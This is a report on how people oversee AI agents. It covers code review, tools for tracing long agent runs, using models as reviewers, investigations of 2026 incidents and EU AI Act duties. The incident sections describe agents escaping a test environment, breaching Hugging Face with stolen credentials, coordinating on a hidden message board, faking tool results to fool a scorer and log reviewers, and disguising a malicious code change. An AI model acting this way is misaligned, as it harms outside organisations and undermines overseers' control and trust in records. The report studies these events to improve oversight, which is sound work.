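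Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who found agents' code hard to review. One of the developers' shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is consistent with the earlier argument that people skip checks they expect to take more effort than they save. The interviews don't show how common the shortcut is, because 12 of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers and all 17 had experience with agents. Less experienced users may find review even harder.

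Whether the shortcut is reasonable depends on the tests. If an experienced team has written them over several years to cover the failures it cares about, passing them is good evidence that the code works. If they cover only the basic functions, or if the agent wrote them to match its own code, passing is much weaker evidence. A participant in the Python study said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", even though the instructions warned against assuming this.

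The developers' earlier oversight could make the later review easier. Someone who writes down "refunds reduce the balance" before the agent starts has a specific requirement to test when it finishes. Without that requirement, she has to work out from the finished code what could have gone wrong, and most of the reviews in the Python study failed at that step.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest a display that clarifies what passing tests establish and highlights the requirements they don't cover. For the club's accounts, "All tests pass" might become "All tests pass. No test includes a refund." A reviewer would then know to try a refund next. Nobody in their study used such a display, so its benefit is unproven.

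### Reviewing a run that lasted hours

The reviews described so far concern short tasks with one correct answer. Some agents now do research for hours, and the reviewer returns to many papers, experiments and reports. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents for such work, and all 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples when it should have used 2,000. An agent's self-report omits most of its actions, so it could easily leave out that choice.

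The Atlas system rearranges the agent's run as a tree, with the user's research question at the root and each of the agent's turns as a node. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it postponed, and which it ruled out and why. Clicking a node shows what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was meant to help answer the question. A reviewer can also trace a finding back to the decision that led to it. Separate views show the same papers and results as a table, a timeline or a graph of how they relate.

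Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one with Atlas and one with a standard workspace consisting of a chat window and document viewer. The runs averaged 84 minutes and produced about 170 items each. Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace. The chat window contained the same information about rejected and postponed options, but people had trouble finding it there.

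These are all participants' ratings, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether Atlas makes verification more accurate. The specification interface and HANSEL both raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy, and Atlas might do the same.

During a week of free use by six of the participants, one researcher concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully. The tree then showed him that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Studies should plant errors of this kind and count how many of them reviewers find.

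The tree relies on the agent's stated reasons, which may not be its actual reasons. If the agent never wrote that it was choosing between 20 samples and 2,000, the tree may have no branch for that choice, and a reviewer would have to open the experiment's code to find it.

### Can another model do some of the reviewing?

For all of these aids, a person or a model must first read the trace and pick out what matters. In the specification study, the researchers did this by hand, so the study doesn't show how people would do if a model made the selection and got some of it wrong. HANSEL uses a model. When Zhang and colleagues tested its page selection, the model missed 29 of the 211 pages that two people had marked as necessary for tracing the agents' answers, and added 45 that they had not marked.

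A reviewer who read only the model's selection would look at 227 pages instead of 497, but would miss roughly one necessary page in seven. Of the 532 details the model highlighted, 446 were relevant and visible on the page. Some of the others came from the model's own reasoning, which it had mistaken for the page's content. A reviewer looking at the live page can see that this text isn't there, but she might not notice the error in a written summary.

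Models seem to do worse when they have to judge whether the record supports a claim. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check self-reports against logs was too lenient to rely on, at least for the harder claims. That study and HANSEL used different models and tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest letting a model point to evidence before letting it decide whether the work is correct.

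None of these studies compares how many errors people find with and without a model's verdict. A correct verdict could help, but a wrong one, like a green tick beside an unmet requirement, might make the reviewer more confident in a result she would otherwise have checked.

A safer way to use a second model may be to have it propose tests for the reviewer to run. For the club's accounts, it could read the requirements and suggest trying a charge with an equal refund. If the balance came out wrong, the reviewer would have evidence of the defect that didn't depend on the model's judgement. A useless suggestion would waste a minute of her time. However, she couldn't assume the suggestions were complete, because a model that overlooked refunds wouldn't suggest testing them.

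## What did log reviews of real incidents establish, and what did they miss?

In the experiments described so far, reviewers knew which run to check and the researchers knew the right answer. After a real incident, someone first has to discover that it happened.

Three incidents in 2026 show how long that can take. During a July test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software, its agents escaped the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

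| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | Up to 17 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks |

The Hugging Face delay was the shortest, and in that case the victim noticed first. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. An owner is probably less likely to notice an agent that only opens a few files.

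### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI describes several earlier signs in its technical report on the incident. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it needed. The note was on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access.

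On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had made the server unavailable, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave each other messages.

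Some employees had read the warning in the logs, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

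OpenAI discovered the intrusion after a monitoring alert, not by reviewing the agents' work. On 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual account activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents were by then causing separate damage. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. The two companies' separate records pointed to the same event, which is much stronger evidence than either company's log alone.

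OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but responders had already received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the monitoring system.

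### What did the outside reviewers have?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days there over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the full chain of thought. The reviewers also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

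METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates under review, could redact non-public information, and limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside reviewers affected its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

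The reviewers began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. To check how much of the related activity these covered, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Its larger check put the coverage at roughly 30%, so the original search had missed most of the related activity.

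For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler, broader search for any transcript from the evaluation that mentioned the message board's address. It returned 1,196. When METR repeated its check with another 100 messages, it found the exact action that had written 93 of them and traced another six to an agent or its script. Other reviewers could use the same method by taking random entries from one record and seeing how many they can find in another.

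### How solid are the counts?

METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The evidence for these figures varies.

The number of agents is close to the number of transcripts that mention the board, which anyone with the data could check by searching the text. Counting messages was harder because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of short entries. METR had to reassemble 1.2 million entries into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with some left over. When a model instead picked out important messages from the transcripts, the count was about 110,000. METR thinks that figure is too high, largely because it includes messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

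The figure of 700 would be smaller under a narrower definition of taking part. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials.

The reviewers also had to reconstruct when things happened, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. Sometimes an agent happened to see a clock, for instance by running a command that printed the date. METR estimated the times in between with

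t(k) = t₁ + (k / n) · (t₂ − t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps from one to the other, and k is the position of the step in question. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 20 steps later, 14:10, the fifth step gets an estimated time of 14:02:30. The estimate would be badly wrong if the first step had taken nine minutes.

METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Stretches with many known times are also overrepresented in the test. This uncertainty matters when reviewers ask which agent had an idea first. METR credits one agent with introducing a technique for faking tool results that others then copied. At least three agents appear to have done it earlier, but their estimated times may be wrong. Reviewers would not have needed these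 estimates if the transcripts had included a time for every action.

Counting can also help explain an incident. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is good evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, though it doesn't prove that every unsolved task was impossible.

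### Did the agents know they were doing something wrong?

In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating. The article drew on Hugging Face's report, and a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems, but presumably not what they wrote while deciding to do it.

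The METR reviewers could read that reasoning, and they found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Ethical doubts rarely stopped the others, although one agent vetoed another agent's proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and the second agent complied.

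Such admissions are stronger evidence than reassuring reasons, but it is less certain how common they were, because METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for them.

### What were they trying to gain?

The two reviews differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as cheating by looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

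According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

To study motives, METR had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they gave. The model tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for a solution or for records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30%.

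These numbers are rough because METR didn't have time to inspect the classifications closely, and it says the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Some agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful. The overlap between 97 and 89 suggests that most agents wanted both, in which case OpenAI and METR may differ mainly in emphasis. An action log alone could not reveal the motive, because an agent would download the same private dataset for either reason. The agents' written reasoning may also omit some of their motives.

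The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would hinder an agent that was looking for them, but not one that already had the answer and was trying to deceive the scorer.

### Had the agents altered the record?

Reviewers can normally check an agent's claims against a log because the agent doesn't write the log. In this incident, some agents learned to interfere with their tool calls so that the transcript showed a fake result, or even a fake command. In one test, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". METR found this kind of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

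All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. But METR cannot rule out forgeries good enough to escape notice. Its search also missed at least one known case, by the agent that had started the main message board.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. However, METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither organisation addresses the discrepancy.

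Agents might also have changed the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained the ability to edit it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and it thinks significant changes are unlikely. A second record outside the agents' reach, like the one Dai and colleagues built, would have made it much easier to check both the board and the transcripts.

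The two reviews even give different counts of the working Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI says 14, while METR says two. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not have compared the two figures.

### Letting a model read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The reviewers could read only selected parts, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. METR estimates that the same model ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

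The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the reviewers often had to trust the agents' descriptions of the transcripts. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers caught these errors only after some time, and they expect others remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second analysis agent to check, it replied that the first may have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed if the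 model had been.

This bias affects some findings more than others. METR reports that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but a reader that makes excuses for agents could easily miss such cases, so that finding deserves caution. METR also found that between three and six agents considered warning a human about what was happening, and that none of them gave a warning. A charitable reader would be more likely to overcount these agents than to miss them, so the low count is easier to believe.

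### What was nobody looking for?

METR ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour. An earlier search for deception had missed the faked tool results. METR came across them during follow-up work on its last visit and only then designed a search for tampering. If OpenAI had not invited the reviewers back, they would probably have published without finding the faked results.

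The agreed scope did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had led to the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to cover root causes and planned remedies, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI investigated the training itself by reviewing the reasoning its models had written. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. An overseer who watched only the overall rate would have missed this. OpenAI had previously monitored agents' reasoning mainly when its own staff used them for coding, and less in research runs like these. Confirming these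 findings was outside METR's scope.

The reviewers also couldn't explain how the attack ended. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down, but doesn't know what. Activity had already fallen when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Without an explanation for the shutdown, we can't tell how much further the agents would have gone.

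Breaches during a misconfigured test, as in the Anthropic incident, can go unreported for months, possibly because a company that believes its evaluation is sealed off has little reason to search the logs for contact with outsiders. In the Medicare case, an access record can establish that an agent opened a file on 18 June. Whether the agent understood that the file wasn't public is a matter of interpretation, and a reviewer would need at least its instructions and reasoning to judge.

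OpenAI told the government about the Medicare files between 10 and 40 days after learning about them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI asked about the credentials on 20 July, the two companies compared their findings that day, and OpenAI concluded the same day that its agents were probably involved. A portal's owner can make such a comparison only if it knows there is something to look for and still has its access records from June.

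## What must overseers understand about the system itself?

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI staff received an alert but let the agents keep running. They seem not to have understood what the agents' behaviour meant or where it could lead.

Human-factors researchers call this kind of understanding situation awareness. Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Before a hard reset, a developer might perceive that `git status` lists four edited files, understand that Git has no copy of the edits, and project that the reset will destroy them. She could fail at any level. Someone new to Git, for example, may read the list correctly and still expect to recover the edits after the reset.

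Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned this theory into a model of what a machine should show its operator. They were writing for the US Army about robots and planning software, which they also call agents. Their model has three levels of its own:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
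- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is.

Endsley's levels build on each other, but an operator can use Chen's third level without the second. When time is short, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. Chen's three levels roughly match the action, reason and consequence described in an approval request. Evidence has no level of its own, so an operator who doubts the forecast may have nothing to check it against.

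Chen and colleagues intend this information to help people match their trust to how well a machine performs, rather than to increase that trust. If the display shows that a robot is unreliable on rough ground, the operator should trust it less there.

### What did experiments with drones and robots find?

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that tested the model. In the best known, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), students commanded a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. A simulated planning agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions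 or an intelligence report.

The display showed only the basic plan in one block of trials, added the agent's reasoning in another, and added projected outcomes and their uncertainty in the third. Students made the best decisions with the fullest display, both accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They took no longer and reported no more workload than with the simpler displays. In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues separated the uncertainty from the projections. Performance was again best when the display showed everything, but people took longer to respond.

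The second programme used a robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot on a display, which came in four versions. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state best when the display included projections, and showing uncertainty as well brought no further improvement. The choice of display accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how well they understood the reasoning.

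More detail backfired in the third programme, in which participants guided a convoy under a heavy workload while an agent suggested changes of route. One group received only the suggestion, a second also received a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third received the reason and the age of the report ("Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"). The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of route, but adding the report's age returned complacency to its level with no reason. This is probably because an hour-old fog report is hard to interpret, since the fog may have cleared. In a second experiment, participants also had information about both routes, and the reasons seemed to hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

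People who helped to develop the model also ran much of this research, so independent reviews are useful. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for the Australian defence department. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes made performance worse, and the effects on trust were inconsistent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covered 17 experiments, about half of them military, in which transparency tended to be beneficial overall. The reviewers consider the results promising for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, but don't extend that conclusion to people who only monitor it.

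### How far do these results apply to language-model agents?

The experiments in that last review were all published by January 2021, before companies sold agents built on language models. The findings are still relevant because approving a proposed plan is close to what an overseer does at an approval boundary, but some will apply to these agents better than others.

Level 2, the agent's reasoning, probably transfers worst to language-model agents. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the researchers controlled what the simulated agent displayed, whereas a language model writes its own reasons and may leave out what actually produced the action. An outsider can also influence those reasons through prompt injection, but nobody was trying to hijack the drones' planner. The planner was wrong often enough to keep the students alert, while most overseers of coding agents seldom see a dangerous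 request.

The value of projected outcomes seems more likely to carry over. It is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' uncertain results for requests organised by consequence. The students could also correct the planner because they had information that contradicted it. An overseer of a language-model agent often has such information too, since she knows what she meant by "tidy the repository".

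A display covers one decision, so overseers also need to know something about the system before they read it. Bhaskara gives an example from another model of transparency, in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this will distrust the robot's conclusions if somebody has tampered with the sensors, even if the display looks normal. An agent that reads email has a similar weakness, because anyone who can email it can influence its conclusions.

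Some evidence suggests that teaching people where a machine fails helps them. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which some participants learned during training which materials impaired a robot's ability to detect objects. They were more likely to rely on the robot appropriately, for instance by agreeing with it where those materials were absent. In a study of a simulated drone swarm, summarised in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, trust based on the swarm's reliability made people depend on it more, whereas trust based on seeing how it worked made them better at rejecting its mistakes. An overseer who knows only that a system has a good track record may therefore be poorly prepared.

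### Does a person clicking through prompts meet the conditions for oversight?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people can reduce the risks of an AI system only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation and of what would reduce the risk. They also need the self-control to choose an action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight.

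A developer who approves an agent's commands has some causal power, because answering "no" stops the command on the screen. But she can't stop commands that a remembered rule or an automatic check has already let through, and the agent may reach the same end by another route. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, like a stop button that doesn't work. Claude's "Needs approval" setting came close to being one when the chatbot approved an email draft itself.

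Her epistemic access is usually too weak, because she can't tell from a raw command what she could lose. But Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. For the hard reset, the names of the four edited files would be enough, even if she had no idea how a language model works.

An overseer's self-control depends partly on the job, not just on character. If supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight will be ineffective whoever does it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends giving overseers stimulating work and real autonomy. The developer has neither if she spends two hours pressing "yes". The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test fits this account, though boredom explains only some of the failures.

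The developer's intentions are mixed because she wants the agent to finish, and each refusal delays her own work. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them, two duties that may conflict. The developer has a stronger reason to protect her afternoon's edits than a supplier's confidential prices, so her intentions are least reliable where somebody else would suffer the harm.

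According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An overseer who lacked real power or knowledge was not fully responsible for the damage, even if the log names her as the person who approved the action. They caution that legal responsibility may work differently. People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one.

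Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is enough to meet the four conditions, because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge from overseeing a university admissions system. Someone therefore has to specify what the overseer of an agent needs to know.

### Questions an overseer should be able to answer

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight of agents into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. The knowledge category includes the agent's capabilities, limits, controls and typical failures.

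The evidence on approvals and logs suggests a more specific list of what overseers must understand. Suppose a purchasing manager has asked an agent to answer routine questions from suppliers, and the agent can use her mailbox and her department's shared files.

| What she needs to know | Questions she should be able to answer | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Which folders and accounts can it open? Can it send email, or only write drafts? Can it change who has access to a file? | Everything her own login can open, including contracts and salary lists |
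| What untrusted material it reads | Who can put text in front of it? | Anyone who knows her address, and anyone who can edit a shared file |
| How it typically fails | What mistakes should she expect, and what would they look like? | It attaches the wrong version of a file, or reports that it has answered everyone when it has not |
| What the automatic checks examine and miss | Which actions run without a question? What can the check see? | The check may see the recipient and the file name but not where the file's contents came from |
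| What she can undo | How would she reverse each kind of action, and for how long would that be possible? | She can delete a draft and may be able to restore an old version of a file, but can't take back a sent email |

The answers matter most together. An agent that reads strangers' messages, opens confidential files and sends email without asking gives an outsider a way to obtain those files. If the manager knows only that the agent "helps with email", she has no reason to see a supplier's message as a risk. Knowing the first, second and fifth answers would let her see that sending is the action to control.

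Typical failures are harder to learn from a list of features. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer who knows that agents may treat a restriction as an obstacle will look more carefully at a request to change a setting. For the purchasing manager, the equivalent might be a request for access to another folder just after the agent has failed to open a file.

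Asking an overseer to predict what the agent would do tests her understanding better than asking her to recite the settings. For example, a supplier's email might say that the finance director has approved sharing the full price list, and the agent might then ask to send `prices.xlsx` to that supplier. The overseer should be able to say that the approval came from the supplier's own message, that the automatic check may not have detected this, and that she can't get the file back once it has been sent. She would then ask the finance director before approving the request.

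No study has tested whether overseers who can answer these questions stop more harmful actions. General familiarity doesn't seem to be enough, since experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects people repaired. Talone's result is more encouraging because his participants learned specific conditions in which the robot failed. The answers also go out of date, so the manager needs to learn what is different if she connects the agent to her calendar or the vendor changes the automatic check.

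### Is this too much to ask of one person?

Passi and Singh think vendors already ask too much of users. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh reply that builders add approval prompts and pause buttons because these are easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done. They cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birth cities of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Auditing the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

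A user who can't realistically oversee an agent may still be blamed when it fails. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a failure that others helped cause, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. They want builders to make agents easier to inspect and restrict, and the organisations that deploy agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop them. Their fieldwork comes largely from one computational biology laboratory, whose researchers were unusually well equipped to check results.

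For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, who said that most staff in departments outside the digital units had limited digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as another burden. Yet Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the responsibility for agents must move towards these departments, because central units can't follow everything an agent does. The six officials came from one training course and can't represent the public sector, but any organisation that gives agents to busy staff could face this problem.

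*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." It builds on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses touch with the situation, but still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. The purchasing manager might once have known from daily correspondence which suppliers had signed confidentiality agreements. After a year of letting the agent reply, she may no longer notice that a supplier shouldn't receive a file.

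Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired overseers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agents then produce more of these, and people examine them even less. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

The evidence for loss of skill is also less direct than the slogan implies, because much of it comes from people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, and not from people who supervise agents over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of an unfinished plan. That is a good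 reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only a long study of overseers could show how much skill they lose. Passi co-wrote both Mitchell and colleagues' paper and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

Some of the proposed remedies are practical regardless of how large the effect is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, take turns at oversight, and face occasional planted errors to check whether they are still paying attention. They also suggest that the overseer not be the person who benefits when the agent finishes, which addresses the developer's mixed intentions. These measures take time, and planting errors is a form of employee monitoring. A firm might justify them for an agent that makes payments, but hardly for one that sends meeting invitations.

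Dividing up the questions would also help. The vendor is best placed to say how the agent typically fails and what the automatic checks miss. An employer's technical staff can determine what the agent can reach and what they could restore from a backup. The manager can then focus on what only she knows, such as which supplier may see which prices. People who run an agent on a home computer have no technical staff to ask, which is a strong reason for vendors to give agents narrow access by default.

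### When is it enough to check the outcome?

Most of the list above would be unnecessary if overseers only needed to check what an agent produced. People judge much of what they use this way. A passenger who asks a travel agent for a ticket, for example, can check the date and destination without knowing how the booking system found the seat.

Two cases from Passi and Singh's fieldwork show where this works and where it doesn't. In the first, biologists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to stand in for the whole group, when it should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group. The chosen fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent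 had reached its numbers. With different flies, the same method could easily have given a wrong answer.

In the second case, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, he can tell that something has gone wrong without reading the agent's code. The check requires knowledge of flies but almost none of agents. However, the plot can still look right when every label is off by one video frame. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1, and an agent can cause this error by not accounting for the difference.

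Checking the outcome is enough when the overseer can see everything that matters about the result, when a wrong result would look different from a right one, and when she can still reverse it. A draft reply to a supplier usually meets these conditions, because the manager can read the text, open the attachment and delete the draft. The hard reset doesn't, because the repository looks clean whether or not the command destroyed any work.

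The method itself matters if an overseer plans to rely on it again, as the biologists did, or if other people have to accept how she reached a result. Even for a single task, she has to know which outcomes to check. If the purchasing manager doesn't know that the agent can change who has access to a file, she will read its replies carefully but never check the sharing settings.

An overseer who checks outcomes therefore doesn't need most of the theory of how language models work, but she does need to know what the agent can access and what she can undo. Restricting the agent can reduce how much of this she needs to know. If it can write drafts but can't send them or change who can open a file, the manager no longer has to predict how it will respond to a stranger's email, because she can read the draft and open the attachment before she sends anything.

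## What do laws and official guidance require overseers to be told?

For some uses of AI, European law will require companies to give overseers much of the knowledge that the purchasing manager needs. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers any company that places a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

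The Act distinguishes the provider, which generally develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Four articles matter most to overseers: Article 12 on logs, Article 13 on instructions for use, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on the duties of deployers.

| Subject | What the provider must do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
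| Information | Supply clear instructions on the system's purpose, expected accuracy, limits, foreseeable risks and oversight measures | Follow the instructions, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of relevant events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must also stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

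Under Article 14, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
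- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The measures must also match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so an agent that rejects applicants and emails them arguably needs stronger measures than a program that only scores CVs.

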